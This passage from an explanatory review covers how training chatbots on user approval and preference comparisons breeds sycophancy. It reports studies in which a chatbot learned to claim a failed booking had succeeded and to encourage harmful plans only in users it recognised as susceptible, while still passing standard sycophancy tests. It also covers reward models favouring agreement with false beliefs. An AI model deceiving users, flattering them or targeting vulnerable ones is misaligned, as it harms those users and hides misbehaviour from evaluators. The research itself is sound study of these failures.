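Han and colleagues found that answers became more cheerful, and that the extra hearts came mainly in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. They did not measure sycophancy. Their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, so they thought it useful only for tone and style. It also sometimes gave the chatbot a lower score for correctly refusing a request, because people seldom give a heart to a refusal.

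### Simulated users who reward manipulation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked at what could happen if training on approval went further. They trained small language models on approval and disapproval from users simulated by language models. In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure and tended to disapprove when the chatbot mentioned it, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users of a therapy chatbot wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved when it encouraged them. Despite starting with ordinary safety training, the chatbot learned to do so within a few rounds.

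Most real people would not reward a therapist for this, so the researchers also tried making only some of the simulated users do so. Even when these users were just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

Training a model to maximise approval favours singling out even a small minority of users whenever the model can tell them apart from the rest. Suppose that 20 users in 1,000 approve only of encouragement and the other 980 approve only of sound advice. Encouraging everyone earns 20 approvals and giving everyone sound advice earns 980, but encouraging the 20 and giving the 980 sound advice earns all 1,000.

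The researchers assumed that such users exist and wrote the instructions that made them approve of harmful answers. The experiment therefore shows only that training can find such users, not how common they are. The chatbot learned to target them even when their descriptions didn't call them gullible.

Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped more. This filtering stopped the lying in the booking task, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

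Standard sycophancy tests also revealed little. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained therapy chatbot scored the same as the original model, presumably because the test questions contained none of the cues that triggered its harmful behaviour.

Williams and colleagues think paid annotators are harder to manipulate in this way because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. This protection depends on who gives the feedback, and would disappear if users compared two answers in their own conversations.

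### Comparisons can favour agreement too

Researchers had found signs of sycophancy in comparison data before the GPT-4o update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic. The labels included which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. The researchers then estimated how much each of 23 such features affected people's choices when the others were equal. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

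In a second test, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as myths about nutrition, and had a language model write answers that either endorsed or corrected them. To make the endorsements persuasive, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Crowdworkers usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. For the hardest ones, a reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred the endorsement 45% of the time.

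Training on such a reward model doesn't always make an assistant more sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

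Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy, and newer work separates the two. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to judge how agreeable each answer was in three sets of human comparisons, and whether the user's claim was valid. The figures show how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

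| Dataset | Who compared the answers | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of users | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, people tended to prefer agreeable answers mainly where agreement was appropriate. In Chatbot Arena, however, users favoured the more agreeable answer most strongly when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter. Even when agreement is appropriate, a reward model trained mostly on valid claims might learn that agreement is good in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these data to test this.

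Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested publicly available reward models trained on comparisons. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several new replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the rest.

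They also show that agreeing replies can win most comparisons and still become less common after training. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the direction of gentle training depends on the average of log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the chance that people prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one. Suppose P is 55% for nine-tenths of such pairs and 1% for the rest, where the agreeing reply is outrageous. The average is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.28, so training would reduce agreement. In a dataset with no outrageous replies, the same mild preference would lead training to increase agreement.

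Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from making such agreement more common. Applying the penalty would require a program that reliably detects agreement, even when it is only implied. They have not yet tested the full method.

### Sycophancy without human approval

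Sycophancy can arise without human approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model with an AI judge that followed such rules. For 20 values they had picked as likely to cause trouble, the model wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the judge followed rules that favoured the opposite of each value.

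A model can also become more sycophantic without any further training. When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were invented and the questions were designed to invite agreement, so the increases in real use may differ. Still, the result makes it plausible that memory contributed to the sycophancy users saw in April 2025.

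### Encouragement, agreement and who responds

People might reward an agreeable chatbot for at least three reasons. They may want to encourage it, as players seem to have encouraged Sophie. They may enjoy hearing that they are right. Or the people who enjoy agreement may be more likely to press the button, so that their taste is overrepresented in the feedback.

This last kind of selection can be severe. Suppose users are satisfied with 80% of a chatbot's answers, and click thumbs-up on 1% of those but thumbs-down on 10% of the others. A thousand answers would then receive 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, for an approval rating of 29% rather than 80%. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, mention a real system whose rating rose from 34% to 83% when corrected for who responds.

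One proposed correction to user ratings groups conversations by topic and estimates how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave a rating in each group. In simulations, raw ratings were off by 25 to 43 percentage points, and corrected ones by 4 to 13. The correction needs a rough estimate of these response rates in advance. Without one, many combinations of quality and response rates fit the same ratings equally well, and the estimates were off by 22 to 33 points.

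A chatbot looks worse than it is when dissatisfied users are more likely to rate it, but this doesn't in itself reward flattery. That requires users who like flattery to give feedback more often than those who don't. Suppose 10% of users like flattery and give a heart to 1% of flattering answers, while 90% prefer candour but give a heart to only 0.05% of candid ones. If 100,000 users each saw one answer of each kind, flattery would get 100 hearts and candour 45. If they all had to choose between the two answers, candour would win by nine to one.

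Paid annotators are asked to judge every pair they receive, so differences in who chooses to click can't explain why the choices in HH-RLHF lean towards agreement. The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' test of misconceptions were judging answers to somebody else, so they couldn't have favoured an answer for agreeing with a view they had expressed. They may have found the false answers convincing, or already believed the misconceptions. Either would be a further cause of sycophancy, and requiring people to respond or asking them for comparisons would not remove it.

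Shapira and colleagues suspect that much sycophancy comes from raters who share the user's misconceptions. If so, reward models should be more sycophantic when people judge answers to their own prompts, because the rater is then the user. The strong preference for agreement with invalid moral claims in the Chatbot Arena data is consistent with this idea, but equally consistent with people enjoying agreement. The three datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that answered them.

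Evidence that people want to encourage the learner comes mainly from robots and games. For example, *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) cites an experiment in which 17% of people kept giving positive feedback to a Tetris agent that was playing terribly. Neither OpenAI nor Meta reports asking users why they pressed a button.

An experiment could separate these causes by having three groups judge the same answers: users who volunteer, randomly chosen users who have to respond, and people outside the conversation. The difference in ratings between the first two groups would measure selection, and the difference between the last two would measure the effect of judging a reply to oneself. Telling only half of the users that their ratings will train the chatbot would show whether users are trying to encourage the chatbot.

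### User signals in products

In 2026, Meta described a more cautious use of reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in conversations on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers trained models to predict user behaviour, including thumbs-up, hearts and whether the user replied within ten minutes. They found these data noisy even after heavy filtering, so the main reward came from trained annotators who compared answers.

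They used only two of the predictions, for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation, and only to help choose which generated answers to include in the training data. They call using such signals directly in reinforcement learning an open research question.

Meta asked annotators which answer was more engaging, so their comparisons did not guard against chasing approval. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased use of the product in week-long trials. The exception was version 12. On users' conversations, the reward model scored its answers above the previous version's in 70.7% of cases, but engagement depth, the researchers' term for the time or effort active users put into the product, fell by 2.9%. In the same kind of comparison on conversations from Meta's internal testing, version 12 won only 43.7% of cases. It also used far more emojis. The researchers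 concluded that they had trained too hard against the reward model.

Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two figures as a warning, and aim to keep the reward model's preference for a new version near 60% and below 65%. They also discard comparisons in which the answers differ too much in length or number of emojis, and watch for such habits throughout training. These safeguards could catch a model that exploits its reward model, but not one that gives users flattery they enjoy. They list preachiness, needless refusals and positive sentiment among the main traits they monitor, but not agreement with false claims.

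Another approach is to learn from what users write when an answer is wrong. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes using a language model to find complaints, corrections and requests for clarification in real conversations. The researchers discard praise because they want to improve answers. They also discard corrections that reflect one person's taste, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A written correction identifies the fault, which a thumbs-down can't do. But users can also "correct" an answer that was right, and a model trained on those corrections would learn to defer to users who are wrong.
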